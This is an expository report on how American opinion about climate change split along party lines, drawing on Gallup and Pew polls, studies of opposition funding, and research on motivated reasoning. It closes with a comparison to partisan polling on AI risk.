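Bob Inglis, a conservative House member from South Carolina, voted against the 2009 bill. He preferred a carbon tax with an equal cut in payroll taxes. Because this would have raised no net revenue, it did not conflict with the wording of the Americans for Prosperity pledge. He lost the June 2010 Republican runoff to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, by 71 percent to 29.

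Inglis had other problems besides climate. He had voted for the 2008 bank bailout and against sending more troops to Iraq, and he had supported a formal rebuke of a fellow South Carolina Republican who shouted "You lie!" at President Obama. He later described his position on climate as the most enduring of his heresies. His defeat, like Alex Bores's in Manhattan, had several possible causes, and a single defeat can't show which of them mattered. But other Republicans could take a warning from it without knowing the true cause, and a 42-point loss is a much stronger warning than a four-point one.

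By the autumn, McCright and Dunlap write, scepticism about climate change had become a litmus test for Republican candidates, and virtually all those running for Congress endorsed some degree of it. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011), a reply to their article, quotes the newly elected Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky describing cooperation with international climate efforts as "anti-American and anti-freedom". Gingrich, running for president in 2011, called his advertisement with Pelosi the dumbest thing he had done in years.

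### The party gap in Gallup's polls

Each March Gallup asks about 1,000 American adults when they think the effects of global warming will begin. McCright and Dunlap used the ten polls from 2001 to 2010, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives the figures for March 2026. The table shows the share who said the effects had already begun. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures where those exist, so some differ by a point from the difference between the rounded shares.

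| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2002 | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
| 2003 | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 points |
| 2005 | 64% | 41% | 22 points |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 points |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

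Each poll includes only a few hundred members of each party, so a change of four or five points from one year to the next may be chance, but the long trend is far too large to be. McCright and Dunlap also checked whether the makeup of the Republican Party had changed, since fewer people called themselves Republicans by 2010. Those who remained were slightly older, richer and more conservative, but not by enough to account for the trend.

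Between 2001 and 2008 the gap between the parties grew mostly because the Democratic share rose by 15 points, while the Republican share fell by seven. Over the next two years the Republican share fell by another 13 points and the Democratic share also slipped. Since 2010 the gap has grown by another 13 points, almost entirely because Democrats have become more certain. The Republican share is within a point of its 2010 level.

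Most of the sudden Republican fall had happened by March 2009, which rules out several popular explanations. The House had not yet voted on cap and trade, Inglis had not lost, and the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that shaped the 2010 primaries, had barely begun. Hackers did not publish the emails of British climate scientists, which sceptics used to allege fraud, until November 2009. Between the March 2008 poll and March 2009, the financial system had nearly collapsed and Democrats had won the presidency with a promise to pass a climate law.

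The national total shows almost none of the partisan split. In 2001, 54 percent of Americans thought the effects of climate change had begun, and 61 percent think so now.

The parties have also moved apart on what is causing the warming. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans told Gallup that pollution from human activities was the main cause. By 2026 the figures were 90 percent and 28 percent, and the gap had grown from 20 points to 62. The Pew Research Center, which also lets people answer that they aren't sure, finds a smaller gap. According to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), three quarters of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans blamed human activity, a gap of 54 points. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of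 Republicans wanted the federal government to do more, and that this gap has not fallen below 51 points in the ten years Pew has asked.

### What the money paid for

The sociologist Robert Brulle published the best-known estimate of the money behind climate opposition in 2014. He collected the tax returns of 91 think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that had opposed action on climate change, and found that their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. This total includes money for unrelated work, such as the Heritage Foundation's work on taxes, welfare and defence, so newspapers were wrong to report it as a billion dollars a year spent on denying climate change.

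*Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021) tried to estimate how much 128 organisations spent on climate. It used a computer model to estimate what fraction of each group's web documents, 615,000 in all, concerned climate or energy, then multiplied the group's yearly spending by that fraction. The estimated total averaged about $36 million a year from 2003 to 2018 and peaked at $57 million in 2012. The method is crude, since one lobbyist may cost more than a hundred articles. The estimate also leaves out trade associations, through which oil companies do much of their own lobbying, so it is probably too low for the whole effort.

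Even so, two years of this funding comes to only $72 million, a little less than AI super PACs spent on House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle. But according to Brulle and colleagues, conservative foundations paid the same organisations year after year to develop a consistent message, while progressive foundations tended to pay for separate short projects. After twenty years of steady funding, a think tank can supply a witness for every hearing, whereas an election advertisement stops working within weeks.

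The money is also less clearly from industry than people often assume. The largest identifiable donors were the Scaife, Bradley and Koch family foundations and Donors Trust, a fund that passes on donations without naming the donors. Of these, the Kochs have the most obvious stake in fossil fuels. Brulle and colleagues could not identify the source of 74 percent of the contributions.

Justin Farrell, another sociologist, asked whether organisations with corporate funding made different arguments. Farrell (2015) mapped the ties between 164 organisations that disputed climate science or policy and 4,556 individuals. For a companion paper, he collected all 40,785 texts that the organisations had written about climate change between 1993 and 2013. DeSmog, a website that investigates opponents of climate policy, reported that 84 of the organisations had taken money from ExxonMobil or groups linked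 to the Kochs. Those 84 wrote about different topics from the rest, and over time they put more weight on the ideas that the climate changes in natural cycles and that carbon dioxide is beneficial.

Farrell's comparison can't show whether Exxon changed what groups wrote or sought out groups that were already writing what it wanted. Either way, more of that material reached the public, but the money created the argument only in the first case.

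Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues faced the same problem in studying members of Congress, but they had better data. In *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment* (2020), they matched oil and gas contributions with members' voting scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, and compared 14 pairs of consecutive elections between 1990 and 2018. If money changes votes, a large contribution in one cycle should come before a worse environmental record in the next. If companies reward members who already vote their way, the bad record should come first.

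In 13 of the 14 pairs of cycles, a bad record predicted larger contributions from oil and gas later. On average, a score ten points lower in one cycle predicted an extra $1,700 in the next. In the other direction, $10,000 in contributions predicted a score only about a tenth of a point lower, and the effect was statistically significant in only two pairs.

This fits the older research on contributions and votes, but money could still matter in two ways. If contributions reliably follow certain votes, a member may vote that way because they expect the money. Money could also change who gets the nomination, which Goldberg and colleagues couldn't detect because they could study only members who stayed in office from one cycle to the next. Inglis drops out of such a comparison when he loses, and Gowdy enters it already holding the view that the party's voters preferred. The study also did not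 cover super PACs or pledges.

In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify about 110,000 paragraphs on climate from congressional floor speeches since 1994. A Republican's speech on climate was about 12 times as likely as a Democrat's to contain a "contrarian" claim. Fossil-fuel contributions and local fossil-fuel jobs made such claims slightly more common, but among Republicans alone the effect of contributions was too weak to distinguish from zero. How conservative the member was mattered much more.

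The contrarian category is broad. About a third of the claims in it were that climate policies cost too much, which a member can honestly say without disputing any science. Claims that the world is not warming, or that people are not the cause, were rare in both parties, though Republicans made them at least 40 times as often as Democrats.

### What the politicians' signals did

The rival explanation starts from the fact that voters rarely read think tanks' reports and mostly learn about climate change from politicians in the news. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that in the 1990s, conservatives who paid attention to politics were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. Once the media presented climate change as a party dispute, following the news became perhaps the strongest predictor of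 conservatives' doubts.

Tesler used evolution as a comparison because many conservatives reject it too. Their views on evolution were unrelated to how much political news they took in, which suggests that they get those views from somewhere else, such as church. He also compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where interest in politics predicted both doubt about climate change among conservatives and belief in it among liberals. Conservatives elsewhere also dislike regulation, so that alone can't produce the American pattern.

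McCright and Dunlap's Gallup data also show a wider partisan gap among people who said they understood global warming better. Among those who said they understood it very well, 79 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans thought its effects had begun. Among those who said they understood it less well, the figures were 62 and 44 percent. Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that voters divided by party on the issue only as they learned what their leaders thought. If the split came mainly from temperament or self-interest, people who pay little attention to politics should be about as divided as those who follow it closely.

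These findings leave open whose signals mattered. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), Merkley and Stecula argue that Democratic leaders contributed to Republican voters' doubts about climate change, as well as the Republican leaders who are usually held responsible. They combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and used software to track which politicians appeared in news coverage of the subject and what they said. Messages from leading Democrats were the most consistent predictor of scepticism, including among Republicans. According to Big Think's summary, Republican doubt rose after Democrats made statements in favour of climate science, while changes in opinion did not predict what Democrats would say next. In an experiment with about 3,000 people, the researchers attached a Republican or a Democratic signal to a statement about the scientific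 consensus, and the responses supported the same conclusion.

On this account, a Republican who saw Al Gore warning about the climate learned mainly that it was Gore's issue. The 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* made Gore the best-known advocate for climate action. Democrats sometimes made climate change a partisan choice themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) recounts how, in 2015, Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, brought a snowball into the Senate to cast doubt on global warming. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, answered that people could believe every major American scientific society or "the Senator with the snowball". Whitehouse was right about the scientific societies, but a Republican viewer who liked Inhofe heard that believing them meant siding against him.

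The Gallup table doesn't fit the backlash account neatly. Between March 2006 and March 2007, the year in which Gore's film appeared and won an Oscar, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun went from 45 to 46 percent. It fell two years later. Gallup's is only one of the many polls Merkley and Stecula used, so its results don't refute the backlash account, but they do suggest that a Democratic messenger was less of a threat to Republicans before his party held both the presidency and Congress and could turn his message into law.

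Democrats also talk more about climate change when they are about to legislate, so a correlation between their speeches and Republican doubt may partly reflect Republicans' dislike of the legislation. The experiment avoids that problem, but it used volunteers from an online marketplace who read one message in isolation.

### How much each account explains

Money is a good explanation for why there were arguments against climate science to draw on. Conservative think tanks had ties to 130 of the 141 sceptical books on the environment published between 1972 and 2005, according to the research review *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*. A Republican leader who wanted to dispute the evidence in 2009 could use arguments that already existed.

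The timing fits less well with the idea that industry money persuaded voters directly. By 2001 the organised campaign had been running for about ten years, yet the gap between the parties on whether warming had begun was only 11 points, and half of Republicans still blamed human activity. Estimated spending peaked in 2012, after the gap had reached 41 points. If the money had worked that way, attentive conservatives in the 1990s should have been the first to doubt the science, since they were the most likely to come across the think tanks' work. But Tesler found that they trusted scientists more than liberals did.

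Politicians' signals explain the timing better, and they explain why the split is widest among people who follow politics. They do not explain why Republican leaders changed position between McCain's nomination in 2008 and the 2010 primaries. The leaders did so partly because they were in opposition to a president with a climate bill, and partly because activists, donors and primary voters would punish a dissenter. Industry money is relevant to the second reason because the Kochs, as McCright and Dunlap note, funded groups that promoted both the Tea Party and climate denial. Nobody has measured how many Republicans would have kept McCain's position without that pressure, and the available data are probably not enough to do so.

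Most plausibly, donors had their largest effect on a few hundred politicians and candidates, who then changed the views of tens of millions of voters at almost no cost. A study that compares contributions with votes, or advertising with opinion, would miss most of that effect. Democrats also contributed to the partisan divide, but their part should not be exaggerated. Their statements may have put off some Republicans, but Democratic voters' belief in warming also rose by 15 points between 2001 and 2008, and a party could hardly have proposed a climate law without talking about climate change.

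### "Alarmist"

Opponents of climate policy called people who thought warming was dangerous "alarmists", much as David Sacks uses "doomer". Inhofe, who chaired the Senate's environment committee from 2003 to 2007, attacked "alarmists" in his speeches and suggested that man-made global warming was a hoax. In 2006 Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that alarmists were intimidating scientists who disagreed. Lindzen was making a claim about evidence when he used the word, since he had published research arguing that the climate was less sensitive to carbon dioxide than most of his colleagues thought.

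Coan and colleagues found that accusations of alarmism in Congress jumped in 2009, when the cap-and-trade bill was moving through the legislature. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues had earlier found, in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), that conservative think tanks and sceptical blogs concentrated on attacking the integrity of climate science and climate scientists. Such attacks let a speaker avoid arguing about any particular measurement.

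The label was sometimes accurate. In December 2009 Gore cited a forecast of a 75 percent chance that the Arctic Ocean would be ice-free in some summer months within five to seven years. That did not happen, and the scientist whose work he cited disowned the figure at the time. A month later the United Nations climate panel withdrew a statement that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which had no proper scientific source. Both claims overstated the danger, and sceptics were right to point that out. Neither error affected the temperature record or the case that people were causing the warming.

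Others used the idea to discredit people by association. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, a think tank that opposes climate policy, put up a billboard near Chicago showing Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, with a line saying that he still believed in global warming. It took the billboard down within a day, and several corporate donors left. President Trump said at Davos in 2020 that "alarmists" always wanted "absolute power" over people's lives. By then a listener could tell which party he meant without knowing anything about the climate. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 71 percent of Republicans said that the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, compared with 3 percent of Democrats.

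## How party loyalty affected the reading of climate evidence

A Republican who thinks the news exaggerates global warming has a reason to discount the next report about it, while a Democrat who trusts the news does not. When enough people react this way, new findings stop persuading one side, or they push the two sides further apart. Researchers disagree about the cause. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people use their intelligence to defend the beliefs of their own group. His critics think most people want to be right but differ over whom to trust.

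### Two readers of the same report

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, can produce this hardening without any bias. It multiplies the odds someone gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that people are causing most of the recent warming. A scientific panel then reports that people are causing it. Ann is sure that the panel is honest and gets such questions right nine times in ten. For her the report is nine times as likely if the claim is true, so her odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69 percent.

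Ben thinks the panel is equally likely to be honest or to blame people whatever the data showed. He therefore puts the chance of the report appearing at 95 percent if the claim is true (halfway between 90 and 100) and 55 percent if it is false (halfway between 10 and 100). The ratio is only 1.7, so his confidence in the claim ends up at 30 percent. The panel then publishes more reports with the same conclusion.

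| Reports so far | Ann's belief in the claim | Ben's belief in the claim | Ben's trust in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| One | 69% | 30% | 21% |
| Two | 95% | 31% | 15% |
| Ten | Nearly 100% | 25% | 7% |

Ben trusts the panel less after each report, because a biased panel is more likely than an honest one to make this claim. By the tenth report his belief in the claim has started to fall, since an honest panel that errs one time in ten would probably have contradicted the other reports at least once. Ann and Ben began with the same opinion about the climate, and both followed the rule exactly.

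If the first report had cleared people of blame, Ben would have concluded that the panel was honest, because a biased panel would never publish that. His belief in the claim would have dropped to about 3 percent. To an observer, he would have seemed to accept only the science he likes.

Motivated reasoning can produce the same behaviour for a different reason. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Kahan, who describes the wish to hold one's group's belief as a hidden third factor that shapes both people's prior beliefs and how much weight they give to new evidence. If Ben suspects the panel because of its record, he is reasoning well from what he knows, even if he is wrong about the record, but if he suspects it only because its conclusion embarrasses his party, his reasoning is motivated.

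### Knowledge and concern about the climate

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested many scientists' assumption that people doubted climate change because they did not understand the science. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Each person rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, then answered basic science questions and 14 mathematical problems.

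If ignorance were the trouble, concern should have risen with the scores. It fell very slightly. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.)

The researchers also measured people's values. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect rank and dislike interference with business, rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and collective responsibility, rated it at 7.4. Concern rose a little with knowledge and numeracy among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among the individualists (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the people who knew most. The same was true for nuclear power.

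Kahan and colleagues explained this by the social consequences of holding a belief. One citizen's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can lose that citizen friends. This could happen to an Oklahoma City oil refinery worker who admitted to worrying about warming, or to a Boston English professor who called the scientific consensus a hoax. On this account, people who understand more science are better at finding reasons to keep believing what their colleagues expect. The researchers called this interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

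The study is good evidence that knowledge did not close the gap. It is weaker evidence that knowledge widened the gap, because a correlation of −0.12 accounts for between one and two percent of the variation in concern, while the two groups differed by more than four points out of ten. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether learning science changed people's views or whether people who already cared about the argument had learned more science.

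Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, studied a wider set of disputes. They used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Views on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution varied with both politics and religion, and views on climate change varied with politics. On all four topics, better educated and more scientifically literate people were more divided. They were hardly divided over nanotechnology and genetically modified food.

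If schooling by itself divided people, it would have divided them on all six subjects. It more likely helps them recognise which side of an existing dispute is theirs. Drummond and Fischhoff also found that people who trusted science more were more likely to accept its findings on all six, a result that Kahan's critics can cite.

Officials' expertise may not stop party loyalty from shaping their beliefs. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites research showing that well-informed officials have more accurate beliefs than ordinary citizens, but that on some issues their beliefs follow party lines more closely than citizens' beliefs do.

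### The skin cream and the gun ban

To test whether people misread evidence to suit their side, a researcher needs evidence with a correct interpretation. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study, which in one version was a trial of a cream for skin rashes.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
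|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream did harm, since 75 percent of those who used it improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. Many people conclude that it works because 223, the number of users who improved, is the biggest number. Other people saw the same four numbers presented as counts of cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for whether crime rose or fell. By swapping the column headings, the researchers could make either answer the correct one.

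Most people (59 percent) got the problem wrong. When it was about a skin cream, numeracy helped Democrats and Republicans alike, and 75 percent of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. When it was about a gun ban, only 57 percent of that tenth did, because numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the reader's politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose politics it contradicted. Among less numerate people, the difference was 25 points.

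The claim that skill with numbers makes partisans more biased, which Kahan calls "motivated numeracy", rests on the 20-point difference between those two figures. The margin of error was 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been as small as four points. The most numerate tenth contained little more than a hundred people, spread over four versions of the problem.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

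The first challenge, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), found that people favoured their own side but that more numerate people did so no more than others. It was easy to dismiss because the study had tested only 66 students, as Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), pointed out. Kahan and Ellen Peters then argued that a fair test needed a large sample of typical Americans.

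Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, ran a much larger test. They published their methods and their standard for success before collecting data, so they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They did not find good evidence for motivated numeracy. People's answers leaned towards their own politics, but mostly by the same amount at every level of numeracy. Where numeracy mattered, the lean appeared only among the most numerate. Some later reviewers call the replication mixed because of that last result, while others call it a failure.

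Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer Kahan's objection. They used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice the original sample, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They tested five topics, including guns, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by about the same amount whether or not people liked the answer. On guns, the topic of the original experiment, the less numerate half showed a bias of 19 points and the more numerate half almost none.

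Other researchers have used the problem in other countries and on new subjects. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested it on immigration in Western Europe. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, gave Swedes data about refugees and gender quotas. Two studies dealt with climate. Nurse and Grant (2019), in *I'll See It When I Believe It*, gave Australians data about climate risk. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, asked British people whether stricter rules had cut carbon dioxide emissions.

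| Study | Sample | Subject | Did readings favour the reader's side? | More so among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues, 2017 | 1,111 Americans | Gun bans | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | Australians | Climate risk | Yes | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 Western Europeans | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | About 1,200 Swedes | Refugees, gender quotas | Yes | Less for refugees, more for quotas |
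| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans | Covid-19 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five political issues | Yes | No |
| Hutmacher and colleagues | 1,754 Britons | Rules on emissions | Yes | No |

The bias has appeared in most of these tests, but few have confirmed the special role of numeracy. The main exception is the Australian study, which matters here because it concerned the climate.

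In October 2020, Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about masks and lockdowns, yet they read the same tables about these measures in much the same way. Their answers followed what they already believed about the subject, with no separate effect of party. The Covid result shows that a wide party gap in opinion can exist without partisans misreading the evidence in front of them. They may have seen different evidence, or heard about it from different people.

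### Distrust or loyalty

Even when people favour their own side, an experiment may not show why. Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed the climate research in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* and concluded that it fits two theories equally well. People may reject findings that threaten their side, or they may be trying to form accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible. Ben was trying to form accurate beliefs, but most of the studies would have counted him as rejecting a threat to his side.

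People weigh evidence by its source, and that is usually sensible. In an experiment reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people doubted a scientific claim more when the person disputing it was an expert or had no vested interest. The effects were small and appeared only among people with more scientific knowledge. That offers another explanation of why the best informed are the most divided. If they pay more attention to who is speaking, they will split further wherever the two sides disagree about who is honest.

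*Why do scientists disagree?* found that conservatives were somewhat more likely than liberals to attribute disputes among climate scientists to the scientists' interests and values. *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* dates the growth of conservatives' distrust of science to the 1970s, so the later party fight over climate can't have caused all of it.

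Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, identified a related problem, which is that Republicans and Democrats differ in what they already believe about the facts as well as in party. If a table seems at first glance to show that gun bans cut crime, someone who already believes this has little reason to check, while someone who believes the opposite will look again, as they would with any other surprising result. Researchers who record only people's party can't distinguish this effect from loyalty.

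So they measured earlier beliefs separately, in three studies. Party identity still affected how people read the data, but no more among better reasoners than among others. Earlier beliefs did have a stronger influence on better reasoners, fairly consistently. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 Americans and likewise found motivated numeracy only when they sorted people by prior attitude instead of party. Glüer and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, argue that even Kahan's own result involves no motivated reasoning. On their view, people sometimes have a motive to think harder, but nothing distorts the thinking itself.

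The trust explanation also has a weakness, because the table experiments asked what the numbers showed, not whether to believe them, so a reader's opinion of the source should have made no difference. Even when Stagnaro and colleagues also allowed for earlier beliefs, people were about eight points more accurate when the answer suited their party. Something like loyalty seems to affect how people read the numbers, but it falls far short of making them unable to see what is on the page. Yu and Opfer also found that drawing the numbers as lengths on a line raised accuracy by 75 percent, including for people who disliked the answer, which suggests that much of what looks like bias in these experiments is difficulty with fractions.

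Evidence also appears to make few people more extreme in their views. In *Contested science*, 11.9 percent of people moved further in the direction they already leaned after considering evidence about climate change, compared with 8.8 percent for nanotechnology. Some of the 11.9 percent may only have been responding to evidence that supported their view.

### Telling people that scientists agree

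If people mainly lack good information about what experts think, supplying it should help both sides. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2018) tested this with 6,301 Americans in *Scientific agreement can neutralize politicization of facts*. Some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Both liberals and conservatives who read this gave higher estimates of how many scientists agree, and the gap between the two groups narrowed. The same was true of highly educated people, who on Kahan's account should have been the best at finding reasons to reject the message.

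The result is evidence against the view that partisans simply reject unwelcome facts. However, people who write a high number just after reading "97 percent" may only be remembering it. Kahan raised a similar objection to an earlier experiment by the same group. He reanalysed the data and reported that the message had not significantly changed whether people believed in human-caused warming or wanted action on it.

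Later work has partly supported both sides. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and their belief in the facts by about an eighth of a standard deviation. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found that the message worked better on people who leaned right or distrusted climate scientists, but did not increase support for public action.

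The Bayesian example may explain why the effect on belief is small. A reader like Ben, who suspects one panel of bias, may be impressed that nearly all the scientists in the field agree with it. But if he suspects that the whole field shares that bias, he learns almost nothing from their agreement.

### Evidence, policy and advice since 2001

The evidence that people were warming the climate grew stronger while the parties moved apart. In 2001 the United Nations climate panel judged it "likely", meaning at least 66 percent probable, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The panel raised that to over 90 percent in 2007 and at least 95 percent in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. Every year from 2015 to 2025 was warmer than any year before 2015. Over roughly the same period, the gap between Democrats and Republicans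 in Gallup's polling on whether people are the main cause of warming tripled to 62 points.

Democrats moved in the direction of the evidence. The share of Republicans who blamed human activity nearly halved, and distrust of the panel alone can't explain that. Ben stops learning from the reports and drifts back towards his starting point, but never below it. A large fall requires another influence in the opposite direction, such as the signals from politicians that Tesler blamed for conservatives' doubts.

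National climate policy came to depend on which party had won the last election. President Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement, Trump took it out, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, with no Republican votes, and Republicans ended many of its tax credits in July 2025 with no Democratic votes. Companies can't rely on rules that change every four years when deciding whether to build factories that will run for thirty.

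Party loyalty did not always prevent the growth of clean energy, since landowners can lease fields for turbines whatever they think about climate change. Texas, which Republicans have governed throughout this period, produces more wind power than any other state, largely because wind is cheap there.

Republican presidents' treatment of scientific advice changed more slowly. When President George W. Bush defended his rejection of the Kyoto Protocol in June 2001, he cited and accepted a report he had requested from the National Academy of Sciences, which said that the warming was due in large part to human activity. In November 2018 the first Trump administration published the National Climate Assessment, which a 1990 law requires, and the president said of its economic forecasts, "I don't believe it." In April 2025 his second administration dismissed the several hundred scientists working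 on the next edition.

That summer the Energy Department published a report by five researchers known for doubting the mainstream view of climate change. The Environmental Protection Agency drew on it when it set out to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. In September the National Academies reviewed the same question and called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". Officials could then choose between two sets of scientific advice according to party. This is poor evidence of motivated reasoning, because an official who wants to repeal a rule has a reason to commission friendly advice whether or not he believes it.

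### What the research supports

Few researchers dispute that the party gap is widest among educated people, or that partisans read data somewhat more accurately when they like the answer. The best estimate of that advantage is around nine percentage points, which is too little to explain a 62-point gap. Most of the division must therefore have another source, probably whom people listen to. The claim that clever people are the most biased is the best-known idea from this research, but it has the weakest support of the major findings.

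Researchers still disagree about whether party loyalty or distrust of the source has more effect on how people read climate evidence. Kahan and colleagues recommended in 2012 that people from different cultural groups present the science, and someone who thinks the problem is distrust would recommend the same. The two accounts differ more over what happens once people associate a scientific body with a party. If loyalty is the main obstacle, a change in what party leaders say could restore the body's influence fairly quickly, but if distrust is, the body has to rebuild its reputation with people who learn a little less from each report it publishes.

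## Whether concern about AI risk has divided by party

In June 2025, two months before Leading the Future registered as a super PAC, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, in which 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Tech Brew (2025) listed three other polls that showed similar agreement between the parties.

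Democrats may have been overtaking Republicans in concern about AI. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Republican concern then fell while Democratic concern rose. If both trends had continued, the gap would have reopened in 2026, with Democrats more concerned.

Pew also reported that the parties differed on regulation, but it asked whom people trusted to regulate AI, not whether they wanted rules. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Since then, pollsters have found gaps between the parties ranging from one point to 24, depending largely on what they asked.

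### Concern about AI in general

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in July that 84.2 percent of Republicans and 85.2 percent of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society, and called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". But the question was so broad that a parent worried about homework and someone who expects human extinction would both have given that answer.

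The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, most of whom took part in both. In June and July, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative. The five-point gap, down from seven points in the spring, could be chance given the size of the groups. When the Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its question in June 2026, 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI, two points more than a year earlier. This result doesn't show whether the parties still agree, because national totals can hide a split, as they did on climate.

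The parties differ more on whether AI is developing too fast. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought it was, a gap of nine points. In late September, a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found a gap of 22 points, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans holding that view (Labow, 2026).

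If the YouGov and NORC polls are comparable, Republicans became much less worried about the pace of AI in the same months that President Trump was arguing against a slowdown. The polls may not be comparable, because YouGov recruits volunteers online, NORC draws its panel at random, and the two may have worded the question differently. But a difference in method would explain the change only if it affected Republicans' answers and left Democrats' almost unchanged, which is possible but not the most natural explanation. Repeating either poll would show whether the change was real.

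In the same September survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, an issue close to catastrophic risk. The shares were similar in both parties.

### Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe

Polls on catastrophe depend heavily on their wording.

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share who were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival at 73 percent.
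- Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cited a September Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.
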